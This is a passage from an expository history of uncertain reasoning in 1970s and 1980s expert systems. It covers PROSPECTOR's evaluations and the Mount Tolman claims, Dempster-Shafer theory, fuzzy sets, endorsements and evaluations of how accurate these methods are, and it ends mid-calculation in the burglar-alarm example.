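When several plausible rules support one hypothesis, the program works out the effective multiplier for each and multiplies them together. This assumes that the pieces of evidence are conditionally independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Heckerman later found the same two assumptions behind certainty factors.

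### The no-updating theorem

In *On the Independence Assumption Underlying Subjective Bayesian Updating* (1981), Pednault, Zucker and Muresan examined these assumptions for cases with three or more hypotheses, exactly one of which is true. They argued that if the findings are conditionally independent given each hypothesis and given its negation, they must be irrelevant to all the hypotheses, so a program could never update anything. Quinlan called this "a preposterous conclusion" and took it as proof that the independence assumption must be false in real networks.

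The argument's conclusion was slightly too strong. Clark Glymour gave a counterexample in *Independence Assumptions and Bayesian Updating* (1985), using a finding that is incompatible with all but one of the hypotheses. Rodney Johnson then showed in *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (1986) that, under the same assumptions, for each hypothesis at most one of the findings can change its probability.

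A short calculation for two findings shows why. Let *p* be the prior probability of one hypothesis. Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities of the two findings if it is true, and let *A* and *B* be their probabilities overall. Write *D* for the probability of seeing both findings, minus *A* × *B*. Independence given the hypothesis and given its negation together imply

*D* × (1 − *p*) = *p* × (*a* − *A*) × (*b* − *B*)

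We now add up this equation over all *n* hypotheses. The priors sum to 1, so the left side becomes *D* × (*n* − 1). The right side becomes *D*, because the findings are independent given each hypothesis. So *D* × (*n* − 2) = 0.

With two hypotheses this is true for any *D*, and the assumptions cause no difficulty. With three or more, *D* has to be 0. The right side of the equation is then 0 for every hypothesis that has a chance of being true, so for each one either *a* = *A* or *b* = *B*. This means that one of the two findings does not change the hypothesis's probability.

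Updating is still possible in contrived cases. Take four equally probable hypotheses:

| | H1 | H2 | H3 | H4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first finding | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of the second finding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Probability of the hypothesis after both | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Every independence assumption holds here, and both findings are informative, but at most one of them changes the probability of any given hypothesis. With only three hypotheses, two findings could not both be informative. The probabilities sum to 1, so a finding that changes one must change another, and two informative findings would always affect at least one hypothesis in common. Expert systems are meant to combine several clues about the same hypothesis, but these assumptions prevent them from doing so when the hypotheses are competing diagnoses.

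How much this harmed PROSPECTOR depends on how a builder used it. The theorem applies when the builder treats several deposit types as rivals, exactly one of which must be present. But a single deposit model compares only two hypotheses, one the negation of the other, and a site may contain more than one type of deposit.

According to Quinlan, Judea Pearl showed a way round the problem in 1982. The builder replaces the competing hypotheses with one variable that has several values. The builder then no longer needs the troublesome assumption about negations, and assumes only that the pieces of evidence are independent given each value. The medical programs that used the simple form of Bayes' theorem in the 1960s had made only this weaker assumption.

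Kurt Konolige, a member of the PROSPECTOR team, tried to avoid assuming independence. He treated the experts' numbers as constraints on the full table of joint probabilities, then chose the table with maximum entropy, which adds the least information about how the assertions depend on one another. Quinlan admired the approach but noticed that its results depended on how an assertion was described. An assertion nobody knows anything about gets a probability of 0.5, but it gets 0.25 if the builder describes it as the conjunction of two others. The computation was also feasible only when the problem split into small overlapping groups of assertions.

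### Agreement with the geologist who wrote the model

The SRI group could not test PROSPECTOR as Yu's team had tested MYCIN, because nobody had measured how well human geologists judge sites. Instead, the group compared each model's scores with those of the expert who had designed it, working from the same data. In an early test, reported in 1979, the scores differed by an average of 10.3 per cent of the scale across 21 comparisons. All three sites in the test were favourable, so it did not show whether the program would reject a bad site.

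A larger test preceded a study for the US Department of Energy, which was assessing the country's uranium. Gaschnig, in *An Application of the Prospector System to DOE's National Uranium Resource Evaluation*, compared the program with Ruffin Rackley, the designer of its model for uranium in sandstone, on eight regions:

| Region | Rackley's score | PROSPECTOR's score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambrosia Lake | 5.00 | 4.39 |
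| Shirley Basin | 4.95 | 4.13 |
| Gas Hills | 4.90 | 4.37 |
| Crooks Gap | 4.70 | 4.26 |
| Powder River | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| Black Hills | 3.50 | 4.33 |
| Oil Mountain | 1.70 | 3.32 |
| Fox Hills | 1.50 | 2.17 |

The average difference is 0.69 points, or 6.9 per cent of the scale. Gaschnig also compared scores for 14 sections of the model in each region, and found an average difference of 0.70 across the 112 comparisons. The program's scores therefore tended to be close to Rackley's on the intermediate steps as well as on the final conclusion.

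These percentages make the program look more accurate than it was, though. Six of the eight regions are good ones, so a program that gave every region 4.5 would have missed Rackley's scores by only 10.6 per cent of the scale. PROSPECTOR did separate the two weakest regions from the rest, but it hardly distinguished among the other six. It ranked Shirley Basin last of those six, while Rackley ranked it second. The group had also used these regions to fine-tune the model, so a fresh set would have been a harder test.

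In the study itself, geologists filled in questionnaires about five new regions, with two to four sets of answers for each. The model turned each set into a score:

| Region | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Monument Hill | 3.32 | 4.40 |
| Pumpkin Buttes | 3.30 | 4.40 |
| Moorcroft | 3.88 | 4.00 |
| Northwest Gillette | 0.10 | 3.64 |
| White River | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Because the network was explicit, Gaschnig could trace the disagreement over Northwest Gillette through the sections of the model. All three sets of answers led to high scores for the broad geological setting. But one geologist's answers led to a score of 0.04 for river sediments, while the other two sets led to 3.92 and 4.79. The geologists could then discuss a few questions about sediments instead of arguing over the whole region.

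Gaschnig also reports that changing the certainty of the inputs by 10 per cent changed the model's output by only 1.2 per cent. Like the rounding experiment on MYCIN, this suggests that small errors in the numbers had little effect on the output, but it doesn't test whether the program combined the numbers correctly.

### Comparison with exact answers

Measuring the error in PROSPECTOR's formulas required problems with known answers. In *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (1986), Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues generated hundreds of tiny networks by computer, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. They had the full table of joint probabilities for each network, so they could give the formulas exact inputs, and any error had to come from the formulas themselves.

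They then assigned new probabilities to the evidence and compared PROSPECTOR's answer with the minimum cross-entropy solution, the revised table that fits the new probabilities while differing as little as possible from the old table.

Of 800 networks, they kept 139 in which the two pieces of evidence combined sensibly. They discarded cases such as two findings that each support the conclusion but jointly count against it, where PROSPECTOR was often wrong by more than 0.5. Random tables contain many such cases, so the number discarded is a poor guide to how common they are in geology.

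The formulas did well on the remaining networks. The average error was 0.014 when the two pieces of evidence were independent and 0.022 when they were related. Multiplying the ratios was usually more accurate than taking the lowest or highest value, even for related evidence. But the largest error in each network averaged 0.055 for independent evidence and 0.083 for related evidence, and errors grew as the evidence became more informative. Yadrick and colleagues point out that builders of such systems care most about strong evidence.

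One of their examples resembles parts of real mineral models. Two independent findings have priors of 0.01 and 0.02. The conclusion's probability starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.60 given the first finding, 0.70 given the second and 0.95 given both. If a geologist thinks each finding is as likely to be present as not, PROSPECTOR's formulas multiply the conclusion's odds by 9 for the first finding and 11 for the second. This raises its probability to 0.84, but the correct value is 0.57.

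The figure of 0.84 is too high. There is one chance in four that neither finding is present, and in that case the conclusion has a probability of only 0.03. Even if the conclusion were certain in all the other cases, its probability could not exceed 0.76. This error occurs even though the numbers are consistent and the findings independent, and two doubtful findings are about the most ordinary input a geologist could give.

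### What happened at Mount Tolman

PROSPECTOR is best known for a molybdenum deposit at Mount Tolman in Washington State. The online glossary *Terms from Artificial Intelligence* says that in 1984 it helped discover a deposit worth 100 million dollars. SRI's web page for the paper by Hart and colleagues says it predicted a "hitherto unknown" deposit. A 2020 article on the Australian mining industry, in an extract on the Taylor & Francis website, says it contributed greatly to the discovery of the ore body.

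Duda, Hart and René Reboh, who built the program, gave a different account in a 1985 letter to the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which Nilsson quotes. They wrote that a mining company had already found the ore body by drilling more than 200 holes in one part of the site, and had planned an open pit there. The company intended to drill further for its own purposes, so the SRI group could make predictions and then check them.

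The group drew maps of the site's geology from the earlier exploration. Konolige had written a program that let PROSPECTOR take maps as input, so it could apply its rules across the whole area instead of answering for one site at a time. The rules came mainly from Victor Hollister, an expert on this type of deposit, and Alan Campbell. PROSPECTOR produced a new map with a score from −5 to 5 for each place.

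According to the letter, the later drilling agreed remarkably well with this map. It confirmed both a large, previously unknown region of ore-grade rock and the areas PROSPECTOR had marked as barren. But the mining industry was in a long slump, and the region was not worth mining. The designers called the success "scientific rather than economic".

PROSPECTOR did predict unknown mineralisation, but it was an extension of a known ore body at a heavily explored site. The date of 1984 is also wrong, since Campbell, Hollister, Duda and Hart published the case in *Science* in September 1982. The figure of 100 million dollars is hard to reconcile with the discoverers' own description of the region as unprofitable.

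The prediction is still better evidence than agreement with a model's designer, because drilling could have proved it wrong. But it covers only one site, and the account comes from the program's builders. It also doesn't show whether Hollister would have marked the same places if given the same maps. Hollister (1983), in *Can Computer Models Aid Exploration*, reports that the program used surface data to pick out the richest original ore at Island Copper in British Columbia, and did the same at other deposits. Island Copper was a known deposit, so that test was easier than the one at Mount Tolman.

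SRI delivered PROSPECTOR to the Geological Survey, where Richard McCammon developed a successor. *Prospector II* (McCammon, 1994) describes a system in which the geologist enters the findings for an area and selects the deposit models to consider. The system scores each model by comparing it with the findings, and lists what matches, what conflicts and what is missing. By 1996 it held 86 deposit models. In outline, it is closer to INTERNIST-1's disease profiles than to a network of rules with odds attached.

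## Dempster-Shafer theory, fuzzy sets and reasons without numbers

PROSPECTOR's builders kept probability and adjusted it where the experts' numbers contradicted one another. Other researchers thought probability was the wrong tool. Some proposed assigning belief to whole groups of hypotheses, some wanted to measure vagueness instead of chance, and a few wanted to record reasons rather than numbers.

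### The objections and Cheeseman's defence

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes objected to attaching a probability to every sentence in a reasoning program's memory, because people do not normally have the information to supply the numbers. They accepted that such a program would eventually need statements about the probabilities of events. Someone who looks up a friend's telephone number and dials it will normally get through. The call fails if the page is missing, the directory is wrong or the system is out of order, and anyone can keep adding to this list. McCarthy and Hayes tentatively suggested adding "normally" and "probably" to logic as operators without numbers.

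Lotfi Zadeh, the inventor of fuzzy sets, objected that much uncertainty comes from vague words and has nothing to do with chance. A doctor can know a patient's temperature exactly and still hesitate to call it a high fever. Wise and Henrion (1985) observed in *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* that the rival methods are hard to compare because they measure different things. Probability measures belief, fuzzy sets measure vagueness, and Dempster-Shafer theory measures how far the evidence supports a hypothesis.

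Peter Cheeseman of SRI replied to all the critics in *In Defense of Probability* (Cheeseman, 1985). He argued that "probability is all that is needed" and that most objections came from defining probability as a frequency. On that definition, the probability of a disease given an unusual set of symptoms is the share of earlier patients with those symptoms who had the disease. If no earlier patient had those symptoms, the probability is undefined, and if only one did, it must be 0 or 1. Cheeseman instead defined probability as a measure of belief in a proposition, given particular evidence. People with different evidence can then assign different probabilities, and they can assign them to events that have never happened.

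Someone still has to choose the numbers. Where information is missing, Cheeseman recommended maximum entropy, the method Konolige had tried in PROSPECTOR. When nothing is known, this method gives every possibility the same probability, so the answer depends on how the builder divides up the possibilities, as Quinlan had noticed.

Cheeseman thought that knowledge of the real problem would usually settle how to divide up the possibilities. His example of a ship lost in the Atlantic shows that this can take some thought. If every square mile is equally probable, the bands of latitude cannot all be equally probable, because the ocean is wider at some latitudes than at others. He concluded that there is "no substitute for a careful analysis of each problem". This is a reasonable answer to the philosophical objection, but it was little help to builders who had turned to certainty factors to avoid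 such an analysis.

He also relied on a proof by the physicist Richard Cox. Cox showed that if a single number measures how plausible each statement is, and the numbers meet a few conditions such as agreeing with logic when statements are certainly true or false, they must obey the laws of probability. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, used this result to compare the alternatives to probability. A critic who accepts the proof has to reject one of its conditions. In Dempster-Shafer theory, the rejected condition is that a single number measures how plausible a statement is.

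Parsons writes in *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* that the people who started the first conference on the subject, in 1985, felt the rest of AI was not giving their views on probability a fair hearing. Zadeh contributed a paper to the conference subtitled "A Negative View", which ML Anthology lists in *UAI 1985*.

### Belief in sets of diagnoses

The statistician Arthur Dempster laid the basis for the theory in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it in *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence* (1976). Gordon and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, proposed it as a replacement for MYCIN's arithmetic. They liked the theory because medical evidence often points to a group of hypotheses without distinguishing among them. For example, some evidence suggests the family Enterobacteriaceae but no particular member of it. MYCIN's rules often had to list individual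 organisms anyway, with certainty factors that Gordon and Shortliffe considered largely guesswork.

Their main example is a patient with jaundice caused by blocked or reduced bile flow. The simplified list of causes has two liver diseases, hepatitis and cirrhosis, and two problems outside the liver, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. Exactly one of the four is present. The theory distributes a total belief of 1 over sets of these causes.

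Suppose one finding supports liver disease to degree 0.6 but does not favour hepatitis or cirrhosis. The set {hepatitis, cirrhosis} gets 0.6. The other 0.4 goes to the set of all four causes, so it remains uncommitted. In probability theory, that 0.4 would have to go to gallstones and cancer. A second finding counts against hepatitis to degree 0.7, so the set {cirrhosis, gallstones, cancer} gets 0.7 and 0.3 remains uncommitted.

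Dempster's rule multiplies each entry for one finding by each entry for the other. The product goes to the causes that the two sets have in common:

| | Not hepatitis (0.7) | Uncommitted (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6)** | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| **Uncommitted (0.4)** | Cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer: 0.28 | Uncommitted: 0.12 |

Neither finding pointed to cirrhosis alone, but cirrhosis is the only cause that fits both.

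The belief in a hypothesis is the total for its set and every smaller set inside it. Its plausibility is 1 minus the belief in its negation:

| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis | 0 | 0.30 |
| Cirrhosis | 0.42 | 1 |
| Gallstones | 0 | 0.40 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0 | 0.40 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.60 | 1 |

Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, suggested thinking of the theory as a database search. For example, hospital records might list the diagnoses still possible for each patient. The belief in cirrhosis then corresponds to the share of patients for whom cirrhosis is the only diagnosis left, and its plausibility to the share for whom cirrhosis is still possible.

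Sometimes two sets have no cause in common. Suppose a third finding supports hepatitis to degree 0.8. Hepatitis is in neither "cirrhosis" nor "cirrhosis, gallstones or cancer", and its products with these two sets add up to 0.56. Dempster's rule discards this amount and divides the remaining products by their sum, 0.44, so that they total 1 again. Hepatitis then gets 0.55, and cirrhosis falls from 0.42 to 0.19.

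The theory can therefore distinguish conflict from ignorance. Saffiotti, in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, points out that a certainty factor of 0 can mean either no evidence or equal evidence on both sides. If one rule supports an organism's identification to degree 0.5 and another opposes it to the same degree, Dempster's rule gives a third of the belief to each side and leaves a third uncommitted.

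Cheeseman asked whether this distinction would change anyone's decision. If one die is fair and another is loaded in favour of an unknown number, the probability of a six is 1/6 for both, and a person who has to bet now should treat them alike. They differ in how much the probability is likely to change after more throws, and a Bayesian can record this as a spread around the 1/6. Cheeseman agreed that the spread matters when someone can gather more evidence before deciding, as doctors usually can. But a doctor cannot tell from the jaundice table whether to treat a patient for cirrhosis when its belief is 0.42 and its plausibility is 1. In *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (1990), Heckerman complained that Dempster-Shafer theory lacked a formal account of decisions.

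### The number of sets

Four causes form 15 nonempty sets, ten form 1,023, and twenty form more than a million. The number grows much faster if a patient can have several diseases, because each combination of diseases then becomes a hypothesis. A program with 600 diseases, roughly the scope of INTERNIST-1, would have 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, and the number of sets of combinations would be 2 to the power of that number. Gordon and Shortliffe suggested dividing the diseases into competing groups first, as INTERNIST-1 did.

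They thought MYCIN would be easier, because each of its rules supported or opposed a single organism. For such evidence, Jeffrey Barnett had found a faster method in 1981, whose computing time grows only in proportion to the number of hypotheses. The program pools the evidence for each organism, pools the evidence against it, combines the two results and then adjusts for the competing organisms. In an example with eight rules, streptococcus ended with a belief of 0.70 and a plausibility of 0.82.

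The shortcut loses the theory's main attraction because it does not allow rules about families of organisms. Such rules would make the computation grow exponentially again. Gordon and Shortliffe left this problem open and had not yet tried the theory in MYCIN. Ginsberg (1985), in *Implementing Probabilistic Reasoning*, put a simplified version of Dempster's rule into MRS, a tool for building expert systems, partly because he considered prior probabilities unavailable.

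Dempster-Shafer theory also requires independent evidence. When two rules support the same organism, Dempster's rule gives the same result as MYCIN's combining function, so it also counts related findings more than once. *Evidential Confirmation as Transformed Probability* (1985) shows that Heckerman's version of certainty factors and PROSPECTOR's likelihood ratios are both equivalent to a special case of the theory.

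### Two doctors who disagree

Zadeh attacked the step that discards conflicting belief. He reviewed Shafer's book for AAAI's *AI Magazine* in 1984, with an example in which two doctors examine the same patient:

| | Meningitis | Concussion | Brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Second doctor | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Dempster's rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The only diagnosis the two doctors share is a tumour, and the product of their beliefs in it is 0.0001. The rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the belief in a tumour up to 1. A program would then be certain of a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely.

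Defenders of the rule can answer that this result follows from the doctors' zeros. Each doctor has ruled out the other's favourite diagnosis, so if both are right, only the tumour is left. With equal priors, a Bayesian who multiplied the same figures as likelihoods would also conclude that the patient has a tumour.

The natural remedy in Shafer's theory is to allow for unreliable doctors by leaving some of each doctor's belief uncommitted. If each doctor leaves 10 per cent uncommitted, meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each, the tumour gets 0.01 and 0.05 stays uncommitted. Milan Daniel, who works on the theory, lists the reliability of sources among its frequently misunderstood aspects. Other researchers changed the rule. Ronald Yager's version leaves the conflicting belief uncommitted instead of discarding it, so almost all the belief in Zadeh's example stays uncommitted.

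The builder can get a sensible answer by allowing for unreliable doctors, but has to do so in advance. A program that reports only the final beliefs also doesn't show how much it discarded. A discarded share of 0.9999 is a sign that at least one doctor is probably wrong.

### Degrees of membership

A thing can belong to a fuzzy set to any degree from 0 to 1, whereas in ordinary set theory it either belongs to a set or does not. A system's builder might set the degree of "high fever" at 0 for a temperature of 38°C and at 1 for 40°C, with a steady rise in between. A patient at 39.2°C then has a high fever to degree 0.6, even though there is no uncertainty about the temperature.

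As in MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, AND takes the lowest value and OR takes the highest. NOT subtracts the degree from 1. If the same patient has a severe headache to degree 0.3, "high fever and severe headache" holds to degree 0.3. This is a sensible way to treat vague words. For instance, repeating a condition in a rule does not change the result.

The same functions go wrong when a program applies them to the probabilities of events that exclude one another. Suppose the four causes of jaundice each have a probability of 0.25:

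| Statement | Lowest or highest value | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis and cirrhosis | 0.25 | 0 |
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Any of the four causes | 0.25 | 1 |
| Hepatitis or not hepatitis | 0.75 | 1 |

The functions use only the numbers for the separate statements, which are not enough to determine whether the statements can be true together. PROSPECTOR applied both functions to probabilities, so its results could be wrong for this reason.

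Zadeh's supporters can fairly say that a degree of membership is not a probability, but an expert system often needs both. A rule may have a vague condition, such as "high fever", and a conclusion that is only probably true, and the system's builder has to decide what the combined number means. SPERIL, a program for assessing earthquake damage to buildings, combined fuzzy sets with MYCIN's certainty factors. Saffiotti notes that its builders later turned to a version of Dempster-Shafer theory extended to cover fuzziness.

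Cheeseman proposed handling vague classes with probability, by describing a typical member of the class and asking how probable the observed features would be in a member. In a second paper, *Probabilistic vs. Fuzzy Reasoning* (1985), he argued that where probabilistic and fuzzy calculations differ, the probabilistic one requires fewer assumptions. Describing a typical member works well for a disease, which has many typical features, but seems less natural for "high fever", where the only feature that matters is the temperature, which the doctor already knows.

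### Endorsements

In 1983, Paul Cohen and M. R. Grinberg proposed that programs should keep the reasons for a conclusion, which they called endorsements, instead of a number. A diagnosis might have a positive endorsement because a culture was positive, and a negative one because the culture came from a laboratory with a poor record. The program can then tell the doctor exactly what is doubtful, and repeating the culture is an obvious next step.

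Weighing endorsements against one another is much harder. One diagnosis may have a single excellent reason for it, while another has three mediocre reasons and one objection. To choose between them, the program needs a ranking of such combinations, which someone has to supply. Cheeseman agreed that programs should keep track of their evidence, but he regarded this as part of using conditional probabilities properly. Without numbers, he argued, a program can at best identify the most probable hypothesis. That hypothesis may still be very unlikely, and a surgeon deciding whether to operate needs to know that.

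Cohen himself was soon using numbers again. Cohen, Shafer and Shenoy (1987), in *Modifiable Combining Functions*, asked experts for a degree of belief in each combination of evidence. Their example is angina, chest pain that comes from coronary artery disease:

| Episode of pain | Risk factors for heart disease | Belief in angina |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | High | 1.0 |
| Typical | None | 0.95 |
| Not typical | High | 0.25 |
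| Not typical | None | 0 |

A formula interpolates for cases in between. If the episode scores 0.5 for typicality and the patient scores 0.75 for risk, the result is 0.59. An expert who thinks the result should be 0.75 can change that one entry, whereas changing the formula could alter every conclusion that depends on it.

The table can represent any interaction between the two pieces of evidence, which separate rules with certainty factors cannot do. But if each piece of evidence has nine possible scores, a full table has 81 entries for two pieces and 59,049 for five.

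### "A without B gives C"

Jon Doyle thought that the number on a rule often conceals exceptions the expert has not yet stated. In *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction* (1983), he discusses a rule that clients in the 50 per cent income bracket who study market trends should invest in high technology, with a certainty of 0.8. Experts readily supply the words of such rules but hesitate over the numbers, and may give different ones on another day.

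Doyle replaced the number with a list of exceptions. His rules have the form "A without B gives C", which means that the program concludes C if it has concluded everything in A and nothing in B. He called the conclusions reasoned assumptions. They are close relatives of Reiter's defaults. The investment rule, with an invented exception, might look like this:

```
R1:  the client is in the 50% bracket and studies market trends
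       WITHOUT  "R1 is defeated"
       GIVES    invest in high technology

R2:  the client needs the money within a year
       GIVES    "R1 is defeated"
```

A program with certainty factors can explain a result of 0.56 only by showing that it multiplied 0.8 by 0.7. Doyle's program could explain that it recommended high technology because nothing had defeated R1. The expert could then add an exception without deleting R1, which would still apply whenever the exception did not.

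When two reasons conflict, the builder has to write a further reason that defeats one of them. To settle whether Nixon was a pacifist, for example, the builder must decide in advance whether being a Quaker outweighs being a Republican. Doyle expected the total work to be no greater than with probabilities, because improving a probabilistic system eventually requires the same analysis of cases, but he offered no measurements.

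He also outlined a way to recover degrees of belief. The program finds every consistent set of conclusions that the reasons allow, and halves a set's weight for each extra statement in it. The result depends on how many statements the sets contain, not on how often the reasons are right. Nixon's two sets are the same size, so the degree of belief that he was a pacifist is 0.5, whether 90 per cent of Quakers are pacifists or only 51 per cent.

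Doyle admitted that he had no complete solution for measured frequencies. One idea was to assume the more likely outcome and correct the assumption when it proved wrong. In MYCIN's drug table, both gentamicin and carbenicillin stopped most *Pseudomonas* samples, but gentamicin stopped far more. A program that followed this idea would assume that both drugs work and lose the difference in their success rates, which was the best reason for choosing between them.

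In *Consistency and Plausible Inference*, Quinlan (1982) tried to combine numbers with an explicit treatment of conflict. He took ten assertions about the economy that contradicted one another and ran them through a version of PROSPECTOR's method. The method rated falling stocks and rising bonds as probable and higher taxes as improbable. Together, these results violate one of the stronger assertions, that stocks will fall only if bonds rise and taxes go up. His program Ponderosa instead divided the evidence into items to believe and items to disregard, so that the believed items were consistent. It could then prefer, for example, a division that disregarded less evidence. Comparing divisions still requires a measure of how much each piece of evidence is worth.

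### Tests of accuracy and ease of use

Bruce Perrin and his colleagues at the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas, who had tested PROSPECTOR's formulas in 1986, later compared several methods. Builders had often defended rough formulas by saying they could adjust the numbers until a program gave good answers. Wise, Perrin and colleagues (1987), in *The Role of Tuning Uncertain Inference Systems*, therefore used a computer to find the best possible numbers for each method. They tested the methods on 109 small random networks, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion, and compared the results with exact answers.

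They included a simple linear equation as a baseline and expected it to do worst. It multiplies the probability of each piece of evidence by a fixed weight and adds the results. Its average error was 0.048, the same as MYCIN's and close to PROSPECTOR's 0.047. A model that assumed the two pieces of evidence were independent, but stored the conclusion's probability for each combination of them, had an average error of 0.006.

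The linear equation, MYCIN and PROSPECTOR all did badly when the effects of the evidence were not additive. For example, a machine might be faulty in 10 per cent of cases when its temperature and pressure are normal, and in 20 per cent when only one is high. Adding the effects gives 30 per cent when both are high. If the true figure is 90 per cent, the linear equation cannot fit all four cases, whatever numbers it uses. The independence model stores the 90 per cent directly as its fourth number.

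Random networks may contain more such interactions than real problems do. Wise and colleagues also left out rules with AND and OR, which might have helped MYCIN and PROSPECTOR but would have required more numbers. In a companion study, *Satisfaction of Assumptions is a Weak Predictor of Performance*, Wise (1987) found that an equation that added evidence on a logarithmic scale was consistently less accurate than the plain linear one.

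The group then used the imaginary machine to find out how easily people could work with each method. Vaughan, Perrin and colleagues (1989), in *Comparing Expert Systems Built Using Different Uncertain Inference Systems*, recruited 60 volunteers from the company. The volunteers saw temperature and pressure readings, guessed whether the machine was faulty and learned the answer, until they were right about 85 per cent of the time. Each then built a small expert system with one of six methods, ten people to a method, and adjusted it until satisfied. The finished systems diagnosed 30 new cases:

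| Method | Correct when both readings were normal or both high | Correct when only one was high | Average number of trials spent adjusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMYCIN | 90% | 31% | 9.5 |
| PROSPECTOR | 85% | 26% | more than 16 |
| Probability, assuming independence | 87% | 74% | 11.3 |
| Linear equation | 85% | 53% | 8.1 |
| Fuzzy sets | 84% | 57% | 18.5 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 93% | 60% | 10.0 |

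When only one reading was high, the machine was working in 80 per cent of cases, so always answering "working" would have been more accurate than any of the six methods. EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR did worse than tossing a coin, and were the only two that were significantly less accurate on these mixed cases than on the others.

The volunteers' ratings of ease of use did not differ significantly between methods, but each person had tried only one. PROSPECTOR's users needed more than twice as many trials as users of the linear equation because they had to estimate 13 numbers on average instead of three.

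The experiment was a limited test of Dempster-Shafer theory. With only two hypotheses, "working" and "faulty", the volunteers could leave belief uncommitted but could not assign it to a group of hypotheses within a larger set. The problem was also much simpler than a real diagnosis, and the volunteers had learned it in one session.

The volunteers who used EMYCIN and PROSPECTOR got poor results, but not because they misunderstood the machine. During training, they had been no more likely than the others to call it faulty when only one reading was high. When they wrote their rules, however, they gave too much weight to those for a single high reading, and those who wrote explicit rules for the mixed cases generally did worse than those who did not. Vaughan and colleagues suggest that the volunteers had trouble seeing how the numbers on different rules affected one another. At least one person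 in each group built a very accurate system.

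## Why separate rules cannot carry degrees of belief

The volunteers in the last experiment wrote sensible rules about the machine but had trouble seeing how the number on one rule affected the others. The notation hides these effects because each rule looks complete on its own. Heckerman and Horvitz (1986) argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that builders had used "modularity" for two different properties, and that rules with degrees of belief usually have only one of them.

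### Syntactic and semantic modularity

A knowledge base has syntactic modularity if the program still runs after someone adds or deletes a rule without rewriting the others. It has semantic modularity if the change also leaves the other rules as correct as before. Randall Davis and Jonathan King suggested demonstrating modularity by removing rules one after another. Many rule-based programs still behave reasonably when this is done, whereas a conventional program usually breaks down if it loses a procedure. This demonstrates only syntactic modularity, since a program can keep running with degrees of belief that are no longer correct.

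Rules whose conclusions are certain have both properties. Heckerman and Horvitz give the example that parallel lines do not intersect. Once a program knows that two lines are parallel, nothing else it learns can weaken the conclusion. If a conclusion is uncertain, other information can change how much a new finding matters. The certainty factor (CF) of a rule should therefore depend on the hypothesis H, the new evidence E and whatever the program already knows, *e*. Semantic modularity requires that *e* make no difference:

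CF(H, E, *e*) = CF(H, E, nothing known)     for every *e*

MYCIN stored one number per rule, which meant assuming that this equation held everywhere. Horvitz and Heckerman point out in *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* that adding up evoking strengths in INTERNIST-1 relied on the same assumption.

The assumption fails, as Pearl (1988) explains in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, because the number on an uncertain rule summarises exceptions that nobody has listed. When two rules, "A usually implies C" and "B usually implies C", have the same conclusion, their numbers don't show whether they share exceptions. Suppose each of two smoke detectors goes off on 10 per cent of days without a fire. If separate electrical faults cause the false alarms, both detectors go off on about 1 per cent of such days. If burnt toast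 always sets off both, the figure is 10 per cent. The rule for each detector, "IF the detector sounds THEN there is a fire", is the same in both cases.

### Three jars of jelly beans

In *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (1987), Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate the problem with three jars. One holds a black and a white jelly bean, one holds two white beans and one holds two black. A person gets a jar at random, draws a bean without looking inside, notes the colour and puts it back before drawing again. It seems natural to write a rule like this:

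```
IF    the bean is black
THEN  the jar is the mixed one (CF = ?)
```

The right CF depends on the earlier draws:

| Drawn so far | Probability of the mixed jar | Probability after a black bean | CF the rule needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| One white bean | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| One black bean | 1/3 | 1/5 | −0.5 |

At the start, a black bean leaves the probability that the jar is mixed at one third, because the mixed jar produces a black bean half the time and so do the other two jars taken together. If the first bean is white, it rules out the all-black jar. The only other possibility is then a jar with no black beans, so a black bean on the next draw proves that the jar is mixed. If the first bean is black, the only other possibility is a jar with nothing but black beans, so a second black bean makes the mixed jar less likely.

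The mixed jar has a probability of one third in every row before the new bean appears. A program given only its current belief in the hypothesis and the colour of the bean would not have enough information to update that belief correctly.

The difficulty arises because "not the mixed jar" covers two jars, and each draw changes their relative probabilities. It does not come from counting evidence twice, since the draws are independent given each jar. The same problem appeared in a milder form with the three organisms in the section on certainty factors, and the no-updating theorem in the section on PROSPECTOR covers the general case.

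Heckerman and Horvitz show that six rules can handle the mixed jar correctly if most of them also mention the colour of the first bean. This works because the first bean always eliminates one rival. If each jar gets one more bean of each colour, no draw eliminates a rival, and a builder needs more than N rules to represent N draws.

### The burglar alarm

Their other example comes from Kim and Pearl's *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is sounding. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home he hears a radio report of an earthquake.

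Suppose that on any given day a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.01 and are independent. Either one always sets off the alarm, and nothing else does. Then:

```
P(alarm)                          = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99  = 0.0199
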